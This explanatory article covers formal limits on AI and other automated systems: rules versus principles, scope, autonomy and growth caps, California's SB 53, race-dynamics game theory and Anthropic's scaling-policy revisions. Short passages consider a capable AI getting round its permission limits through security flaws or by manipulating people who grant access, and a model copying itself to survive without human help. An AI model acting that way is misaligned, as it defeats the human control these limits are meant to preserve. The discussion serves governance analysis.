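# Formal Limits on the Scope, Autonomy and Growth of Automated Systems, and Whether They Hold Under Pressure

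## What formal limits on automated systems are

A formal limit on an automated system is a written rule that restricts what the system may do or become and that someone can check. It is set in advance, so that the decision isn't left to whoever is in charge when it comes up. Examples include a city's speed cap for delivery robots, a stock exchange's rule that trading stops after a steep enough fall in prices, and an AI company's published pledge not to train a stronger model until it has certain safeguards in place. These rules differ a good deal in who wrote them and in what happens to anyone who ignores them.

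Many recent limits concern AI, and three terms come up often. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in many steps using software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

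### Rules, principles and case-by-case judgement

Regulators of frontier AI face a choice between rules and principles, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains with an example from driving. "Drive no faster than 70 miles per hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. The drafters of the rule decide in advance what it requires, so drivers know what is allowed and a speed camera can check compliance. Under the principle, drivers decide what is "reasonable" on a given road, and an official judges afterwards, case by case, whether they were right. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is also a principle. A requirement to evaluate every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release is a rule, though a loose one until somebody specifies which evaluation to use and what result should stop the release.

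Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules cost more to write than open-ended standards, but that standards cost more to interpret and to apply to past conduct. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply work out how it applies to what they are about to do. These considerations favour rules more for motorways, where millions of drivers face the same decision every day, than for frontier AI, where a few developers keep meeting situations that nobody has seen before. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason not to leave the interpretation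 of principles to developers alone.

A more precise limit may also track the danger behind it less closely. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers about "red lines", thresholds that would set off a large response from developers or governments. The researchers were divided, and even supporters saw problems in drafting them. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A former researcher at a frontier lab called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

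Some dangers are also hard to define precisely. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and other members of one of its expert councils, says that a good red line should, among other things, forbid behaviour that is well defined and measurable. It acknowledges that "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" falls short of this standard, because what counts as useful advice depends on what the user already knows and intends.

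A principle can still be a source of formal limits. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a top-level norm that fixes an AI system's permitted purposes and authority in advance, and says that anyone applying it must break it down into verifiable sub-rules for the sector and the tools involved. Only the sub-rules are formal limits, however firmly the norm is worded.

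### Scope, autonomy and growth

Formal limits come in three kinds, and one short city law contains all three. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* records that the city's Board of Supervisors passed an ordinance in December 2017 on small motorised carriers that travel along the sidewalk without a driver aboard. One supervisor had first proposed banning them, but the board settled on permits, and the terms are in Section 794 of the San Francisco Public Works Code.

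A scope limit restricts a system to certain tasks, places, users or purposes. For example, companies in San Francisco may run delivery robots only to test them for research and development, not for ordinary commercial delivery. Testing must stay in districts zoned for production, design and repair, and off the streets that the city lists as high-injury corridors. The robots may not carry waste or hazardous materials.

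An autonomy limit restricts what a system may do without a person's approval. In San Francisco, a human operator must stay within 30 feet of a robot being tested for the whole test. This is a mild limit because the operator doesn't have to approve each crossing, only stay close enough to step in.

A growth limit caps how large, capable or numerous systems may become, or how fast they may grow. For example, one city allows at most three robots per permit and no more than nine permitted robots in total at any time.

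An AI agent's scope is easily confused with its autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish the two using a pair of hypothetical agents. One has narrow scope and high autonomy because it can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. The other has broad scope and low autonomy because it has many tools but repeatedly stops to ask its user for feedback. A scope limit would restrict which tools an agent can use, while an autonomy limit would govern when it must stop to ask for feedback.

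Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They keep the model and its tools the same at every level. In their example, a user wants to understand the effect of generative AI on the US economy. As operator, the user plans the work, and the agent may suggest searches but does not run them without approval. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does most of the work, and the user comments on it but cannot take over the controls.

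Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, whatever the model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, instead includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an AI agent. Feng and colleagues' usage is more helpful here, because an autonomy limit makes sense only if a capable agent can also be closely supervised.

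*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a system's authority to act should depend on the application and its safeguards, and should not rise automatically as its performance improves. The paper also acknowledges that limiting autonomy leaves some risks in place, since a malicious user can do harm with a system that never acts alone, and a well-meaning user can follow its bad advice.

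Growth is the hardest of the three to measure in AI. Robots can be counted, but capability has no comparable unit, so regulators have mostly used training compute instead. Schuett and colleagues call compute only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

### The forms a limit can take

An outright ban is the simplest formal limit to state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of AI red lines partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which all rest on the claim that some risks should be prohibited rather than carefully managed. How well a ban works depends on whether it covers a capability or a use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that regulators can test a model for a dangerous capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use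 only after misconduct or harm has occurred. The same study found that governance in the countries it covers concentrates on uses, while the international debate on red lines concentrates on capabilities.

A numerical cap sets a maximum, such as nine robots or three miles per hour. It is easy to check but always somewhat arbitrary, since no specific problem begins with the tenth robot.

Unlike a cap, a threshold that triggers a duty can legally be crossed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, a developer may exceed that number by any amount but then takes on duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model and reporting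 critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. AI companies also use triggers in their own policies, usually capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

Some formal limits are waiting periods, which require a delay before an action is allowed. A company that applies to test sidewalk robots in San Francisco must post notices at the site for 20 days while the public comments. Proposed waiting periods for AI would bar developers, for a fixed time after training a model, from using it to improve later models.

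Required human approval means that a named person must agree before the system acts. Its effectiveness depends largely on whether that person can judge the proposal and whether the system could act without approval. A rule that exists only on paper can be much weaker than the same rule enforced by software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that a firm cannot meet its duties merely by having a policy for reviewing an AI's decisions; it must use technical means to restrict what the AI can process and decide. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* likewise calls for interlocks that block risky tool calls before they take effect in the outside world.

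Permission usually continues if nobody acts, but an expiring permit ends, so a company that wants to continue must make the case for it. A San Francisco robot permit lasts at most 180 days, and the Public Works Director may grant up to two extensions of 90 days each. To get an extension, the company must hand over all the data from its testing so far and describe any safety incidents.

### Who writes a limit, and who can change or enforce it

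A company that sets a limit for itself can usually change it alone. Most of the limits on frontier models began this way. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, and note that most such risk management remains voluntary. A limit in a contract is harder to change because both parties must agree, but outsiders seldom have any say in it. An industry body such as a stock exchange can bind its members and penalise those who disobey. Legislatures bind everyone within their territory, and governments can bind one another by treaty.

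The Global Call for AI Red Lines favours the treaty route, campaigning for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". Making such lines verifiable takes a lot of drafting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how negotiators might restate broad goals as rules about AI models, data and code that inspectors could check. For example, a restriction on frontier models specialised for military purposes might become a limit on training with weapons data. Such a rule would not cover small-scale AI, which may be enough for many narrow military applications.

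Law can also divide the powers to write, change and enforce limits among different people. In San Francisco, the Board of Supervisors wrote the caps. The Public Works Director issues permits, attaches conditions and can suspend a permit on safety grounds, and so has considerable discretion in individual cases. But the caps apply "notwithstanding" the director's general authority, so the official who deals with the companies cannot raise a cap from nine robots to ten. The fines are small, at most $1,000 a day for each violation. Losing the permit is a heavier penalty. If the director revokes a company's permit for breaking its conditions, the company can never hold another unless the board reverses the decision on appeal.

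SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which the state can enforce. Brookings, a US think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into a form of public accountability that can be monitored and enforced. Developers may change their frameworks, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The public may therefore learn of a weaker limit only after it has taken effect.

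A developer that relaxes a safeguard in its framework and posts its reasons in time has, on the face of the statute, complied, while one that leaves the safeguard in the text and ignores it has broken the law. This is so even though the two may end up running identical systems with identical risks. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General enforces the civil penalty for a breach.

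### Costly tests, and what it means for a limit to hold

Keeping a limit is easy while nobody wants to cross it. A costly test is a moment when keeping it costs its holder money, customers, time or a lead over rivals. A limit holds if it survives a costly test unweakened and behaviour follows it. Four questions decide whether that happened:

1. Did a costly test occur?
2. Did anyone change the text, and if so, before the test or after it?
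3. Did behaviour follow the text?
4. Who had the power to enforce it?

An untested limit may turn out to be strong, but its age alone gives no reason to think so. People often don't ask whether a limit has been tested, because a rule that has stood for years looks strong. San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) still allows three robots per company, the number that the board chose in 2017. That would be evidence of strength if some company had badly wanted a fourth robot and had failed to get the number raised. Without such an attempt, it is evidence of very little. The drafters allowed for low demand by letting a company apply for a second permit if no more than two had applied in the first six months.

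The timing of a change matters because amendments have different causes. A regulator may revise a cap in a quiet year because better measurements have come in, while a company may delete a commitment in the month when that commitment would first have delayed a product. In the second case the limit did not hold, even if the company followed its own amendment procedure exactly. This is not necessarily a criticism of the company, since the limit may have been a bad one. Schuett and colleagues stress that rules go out of date, and one of the interviewed AI researchers warned that red lines drawn too early could handicap beneficial development.

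Compliance with a limit is usually the hardest thing to establish, because a breach may leave no trace unless someone is looking, whereas amendments tend to leave a public one. San Francisco requires monthly data from each permit holder and at least one test session open to city observers. SB 53 relies more on the developer's own account, and prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

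The power to enforce a limit matters most when the party bound by it wants to drop it. A company that writes and interprets its own limit, and alone decides whether it has complied, can relax that limit without anyone else's consent. Under SB 53 the Attorney General can penalise a developer for departing from its framework, but the developer still decides how strict most of that framework is.

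## Why growing systems may need fixed limits, and why such limits give way

The argument for fixing a limit in advance is that automated systems tend to expand through small extensions, each of which looks reasonable at the time. Oversight grows more slowly than the systems do, and people come to rely on each extension, which makes it hard to reverse. By the time a system has visibly grown too far, people will have strong reasons to leave it alone, so they should choose the limit before the growth begins.

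The argument is weak if any of its first three steps fails, for example when nobody wants to extend the system or its owner can switch it off without losing much. If all three hold, the pressures that make a limit worth having will also make people want to drop it.

### Drift towards the boundary of safety

A hypothetical hospital lets an AI agent draft replies to patients' questions, with a nurse approving each one. The nurses change almost nothing, so the hospital lets the agent send appointment reminders by itself, then answers about visiting hours, and a few months later answers about common side effects. The agent now gives medical advice unsupervised, which nobody had proposed.

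A well-known theory of this kind of change comes from research on industrial accidents. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as movement inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers push away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers push away from overload by looking for easier methods. Both move the work closer to an accident. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, and under steady pressure this variation adds up to a drift towards accidents.

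Layers of protection can hide the drift. When a plant has several independent defences, breaching one saves time or money and seems harmless, because it has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's examples include the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, passenger managers let too many people aboard, operations managers pressed for quick departures, and the docking procedure had changed. Each group was saving time or money in its own work, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had used up.

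Rasmussen worked backwards from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organisations that drift for a while and then correct themselves are rarely investigated, so his account explains how drift ends in an accident better than it shows how often this happens. Evidence from AI companies is thinner. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that ethical oversight can formally remain in place while losing its influence over decisions as competition grows. The mechanisms it describes, such as shorter review times and ethics teams that can only advise, fit Rasmussen's theory well. But the study relies on public documents and reports, which reveal little about who overruled whom.

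Rasmussen also gave a reason to expect oversight to lag. Technology changes faster than management does, and legislation is slower still. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Human review can also fall behind because an AI system's actions can multiply faster than the people checking them. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and ten people check them. If the actions double every year while the staff grows by 20% a year, each reviewer's load rises from 100 actions a day to about 1,300 after five years. The reviewers will either stop checking properly or ask for better tools, probably including AI reviewers, which somebody must also check.

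Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundaries of safe operation explicit and visible to the people working near them, and to let them practise handling those boundaries. He had less faith in safety campaigns, which work only while someone keeps up the pressure, and in very wide margins, which people tend to use up. This favours formal limits close to a real danger. Everyone working under a cap set far inside safe territory will see it as wasteful, often correctly.

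### Why a sensible plan gets abandoned

A limit can also give way without any drift, because people expect it to. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they expect that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will find it better to build levees than to let the houses flood. So they build, and the government builds the levees. The announced plan was the best one available, but a government that always picks the best action for the present situation will not carry it out. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

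Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision in it is the best one given what has already happened, and given that later decisions will follow the same principle. In a model with two periods, the optimal plan takes account of how the government's second-period policy influences what people do in the first period, and how that affects social welfare. A consistent policymaker ignores this effect, because by the second period people have already acted. The consistent policy is therefore optimal only if people's early choices don't depend on later policy or don't affect social welfare.

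Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the whole future and shares society's goals but still ends up building the levees, so the problem is not short-sightedness, and wiser officials would not solve it. A binding commitment could, and so could a law against building on the flood plain. Kydland and Prescott mention such a law only in passing, but it suggests limiting an automated system before people come to rely on it, because preventing reliance is easier than taking something away afterwards.

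An AI company's promise to stop at some capability threshold has the same weakness as the government's announcement. Customers and investors will hold on to alternatives if they expect the company to keep its word, but if they expect it to give way, they will sign contracts and build data centres that depend on the next model. Stopping will then do more damage, and the company can truthfully say that it has become too damaging to stop.

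The parallel is not exact, because Kydland and Prescott's argument assumes an agreed goal and doesn't depend on uncertainty, whereas much about the danger of frontier models is unknown. A company that drops a limit because new evidence shows it to be pointless is learning rather than giving in to pressure. But outsiders often cannot tell the difference, since a company under commercial pressure can usually find some new evidence to cite.

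### Racing against rivals

Competition gives developers a separate reason to drop a limit, even when nobody outside the industry relies on the system yet. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much the teams mind losing to one another.

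In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning, which is worth *se*/*μ* per unit of safety given up. It also makes disaster more likely if it wins, and each of *n* equal teams wins 1/*n* of the time. These effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and the teams take every precaution once *μ* is as large as *en*. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half as much enmity, it is zero.

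Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the risk. In the same two-team case, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

These results rest on strong assumptions. There is one winner, precautions always slow a team down, and only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. The teams cannot sign an agreement or punish anyone who breaks it. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success no better than a catastrophe, which probably describes few real companies. The model explains how reasonable teams can reach a result they would all like to avoid, but its percentages are only illustrations.

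Many specialists share the worry about competitive dynamics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if existing practices continued. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The figure summarises opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against.

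### A worked example with two firms

A smaller game shows how large a penalty needs to be. Two firms have adopted the same limit, and each must decide whether to keep it. A disaster would cost each firm 200.

If both firms keep the limit, each earns 50 and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each expects 50 − (0.05 × 200) = 40. If only one drops it, that firm takes customers from the other and earns 80, while the other earns 20. The risk rises to 12% for both, so the firm that dropped the limit expects 80 − 24 = 56 and the firm that kept it expects 20 − 24 = −4. If both drop it, neither gains customers and each earns 50, but the risk rises to 20%, so each expects 50 − 40 = 10.

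| A firm's expected result | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the limit | 40 | −4 |
| Firm drops the limit | 56 | 10 |

Each firm does better by dropping the limit, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps the limit, the firm gets 56 by dropping it instead of 40, and if the rival drops it, the firm gets 10 instead of −4. Both firms therefore drop the limit and get 10 each, though each would have got 40 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the danger. The first firm to drop the limit gains 16, and its rival loses 44.

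A fine above 16 reverses the result if firms are sure to pay it. With a fine of 17, a firm that drops the limit alone gets 39, which is less than the 40 it gets by keeping it. If a rival drops the limit, the firm still has no reason to follow, because it would gain only 14 and then pay the fine of 17.

If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, a fine of 17 has an expected cost of 8.5 and deters nobody. To deter breaches, the fine must exceed 16 divided by the chance of detection, which is 32 in this case. With 10% detection it must exceed 160, twice what the dropper earns, and many firms could not pay that. Better inspection may then be more practical than a heavier fine.

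### When restraint pays without a penalty

Suppose instead that the first firm to drop the limit raises the risk to 22% and the second adds nothing. A firm that drops the limit alone now expects 80 − 44 = 36, which is less than the 40 it expects if both keep it. But if its rival has already dropped the limit, a firm expects −24 from keeping it and 6 from dropping it. Each firm does best by matching the other, so the limit can hold without a penalty as long as each trusts the other to keep it.

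Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that a race between countries to build superintelligence may have this structure, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a good case for rushing too. One that expects restraint would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. Expecting a rival to rush can therefore help cause a race. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

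Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. The risk depends on how far the leading firm has moved ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival reacts.

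Armstrong and colleagues found that more information increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's result differs largely because the firms in their model can see a breach and retaliate, while Armstrong's teams cannot respond to each other over time. Frontier labs release new models often and follow each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether transparency would help them.

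Theorists also disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would deter racing. In the two-firm example it would if the disaster cost 450 instead of 200, because keeping the limit would then be a firm's better choice whatever its rival did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not deter a race to deploy first, because the catastrophe costs every player the same and so cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) nevertheless finds conditions under which countries would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. The answer depends largely on whether a player thinks its own restraint lowers the risk. A player that expects a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway has little reason to hold back. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause training.

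One experiment suggests that people in a race pay more attention to their rivals than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected behaviour to differ between the 60% and 90% groups, but found no difference. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the results are less informative about dangers that everyone shares.

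Competition sometimes favours safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that buy access to an AI model and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. However, this result covers only harms that the provider's customers bear, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

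Where companies do gain by racing, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the exact numbers.

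### How fixed limits go wrong

A limit can do harm even when everyone keeps it, because its drafters must choose a level before they know much about the danger. A limit that is too strict blocks useful systems that would have been safe, while one that is too loose encourages people to treat everything below it as safe, so developers can feel justified in growing their systems right up to it.

Drafters can also pick the wrong thing to measure. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline share, reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs remain free to race. Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not restrict speed. Thresholds in training compute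 become less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount.

Fudenberg and Koh cite some critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. A freeze on capability preserves any lead the largest firms already have, and an expensive approval process is hardest on small firms.

Race models make this objection harder to answer, because they usually predict less danger when there are fewer competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Mergers might lower the risk of an accident while giving a few organisations far more power. Carlsmith counts concentrated power among his main worries about international restraint, because enforcing that restraint could require a single joint project or a militarily dominant country. He is less worried about regulation within a country, where an agency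 can approve products without making them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

Gan describes an alternative to reducing the number of firms. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

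If safe superintelligence could cure diseases, delaying it also means that people will die waiting for it. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, even a perfectly run pause is worthwhile for a few years at most. The value of pausing depends on how quickly the risk falls during that time, even if the risk starts at 99%.

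Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and offers a rough calculation. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could keep achieving reductions of this size for years, though maybe not for decades. A rule that bars progress until somebody proves AI safe could therefore do more harm than good.

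### The case for flexible standards, and the reply

Many of these objections favour flexible standards, under which somebody judges each step as it comes. Rasmussen described American regulators moving in this direction because detailed rules took so long to write. A general duty required employers to keep workplaces "free from recognised hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm, and let employers work out the details. This greatly improved regulators' ability to protect workers. But the public complained that the duty was too loose and hard to enforce, so governments typically made companies document how they met it.

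For AI, Carlsmith prefers standards that apply again at each new level of development and take account of current conditions, such as whether projects outside an agreement are catching up. A rule that ignored those projects could keep careful developers waiting while careless ones overtook them.

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that flexibility works well only if the person exercising it is free of the pressures that threaten the limit. A company that decides case by case will face the same temptation each time, and each exception will look as small as the hospital's. Even a well-informed official with no money at stake faces the problem Kydland and Prescott identified. If people expect the official to be reasonable later, they have a reason to build on the flood plain now.

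But a rule can set out in advance how to respond to different events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from those that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. A limit on AI could state from the outset which test results would relax it and who would run the tests.

Drafters cannot foresee everything, so somebody needs the power to amend a limit. That power is safer with someone other than the company the limit binds, and safer still if amendments cannot take effect while the company is under pressure to drop the limit. For example, an outside body might change the limit only at an annual review. The limit would sometimes be wrong for months, which is a serious drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI, but the company could not remove it as soon as it became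 inconvenient.

### Limiting capability or limiting control

People who accept fixed limits disagree about what to limit. Some want to limit growth by capping how capable AI systems become. Others would let capability rise but limit the systems' scope and autonomy, meaning what they can reach and do.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, takes the second view. Luuk argues that a system's effect on the world depends on its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. A highly intelligent system that cannot act or communicate has almost no effect. A system with extensive control can do great damage without much intelligence, as can a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state, and a cap on intelligence would not prevent this. Luuk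 therefore recommends giving AI systems as few permissions as possible, keeping critical knowledge in separate compartments and requiring independent approval for sensitive actions.

Luuk tested part of the argument with simulated agents searching for useful discoveries. The more intelligent agents chose better experiments, but every experiment took the same time to run. In a digital setting with quick experiments, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps also needed authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. Because a more intelligent agent spends less time on bad ideas, waiting for authorisation takes up a larger share of its total time. The simulation shows how such delays could limit the advantage of intelligence, but it is not evidence about deployed AI and leaves out competition between developers.

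A sufficiently capable system might get round its restrictions by finding a security flaw or manipulating someone who can grant access. Luuk concedes that restricting control is futile if every complex system has a suitable flaw and a superintelligence will always find it. Whether that is true depends on how well people build each system. Luuk also admits that the approach is weakest in purely digital settings, such as automated financial transfers, where an agent may act before anyone can respond. Commercial pressure also encourages companies to remove approval steps that slow their products down, as Rasmussen would have predicted.

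Luuk argues against limits on capability. In Luuk's view, if AI improves itself very quickly, no operator can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, there is also time for restrictions on access to work. The argument about fast improvement doesn't apply to limits that stop a developer from training the system at all, because they don't depend on intervening in a running system. Luuk's objection to these limits is that if one developer holds back, someone else will build the stronger system. But competition can also undermine restrictions on access, because customers may prefer an agent that asks for permission less often.

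A cap on capability is easier to enforce than limits on agents' permissions, which are spread across every business that uses an agent. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on advanced chips from very few suppliers and on data centres that inspectors can find by their size and power consumption. But he expects this advantage to last only for some years, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, and inspectors have no comparable way to find a secret research team.

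## Anthropic's pledge to pause training, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training stronger AI if its safeguards fell behind. This was the central part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which other AI companies used as a model for their own safety frameworks. No law required the promise, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 without ever pausing training under it.

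### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A model that reached a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

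In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's key commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. This was a growth limit because it could stop training as well as release.

Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. One example was a clearly bad actor scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it.

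The tests had to leave a margin for error, so Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in scale between the model it tested and the threshold, and repeated the tests every three months. It also promised that by the time its models reached one level, such as ASL-3, it would have tests ready to determine whether a model required the next.

### Three revisions, October 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of the policy on October 15, 2024, a week before it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its update log, Anthropic admitted to some lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run other tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and not designed one set of tests around the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility in the policy and better tracking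 of compliance.

Several of the changes made the lapses permissible. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the numerical buffer with a general duty to estimate the effect of further scaling. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It did so because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new approach was stricter in that it put the burden of proof on the company, but it replaced a requirement outsiders could check with a judgement by staff.

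Anthropic also downgraded one of the original triggers. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. But the company added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI research, and began writing formal reports on capabilities and safeguards.

In the change that later mattered most, Anthropic widened the emergency exception into a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its own limit if rivals do not keep a similar one. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic did not list the clause among the notable changes in its changelog, but Williams and Freund point out that from then on all its commitments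 were conditional in principle.

Version 2.1 is dated March 31, 2025, which was not close to a major release. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to prepare tests for the next level in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels.

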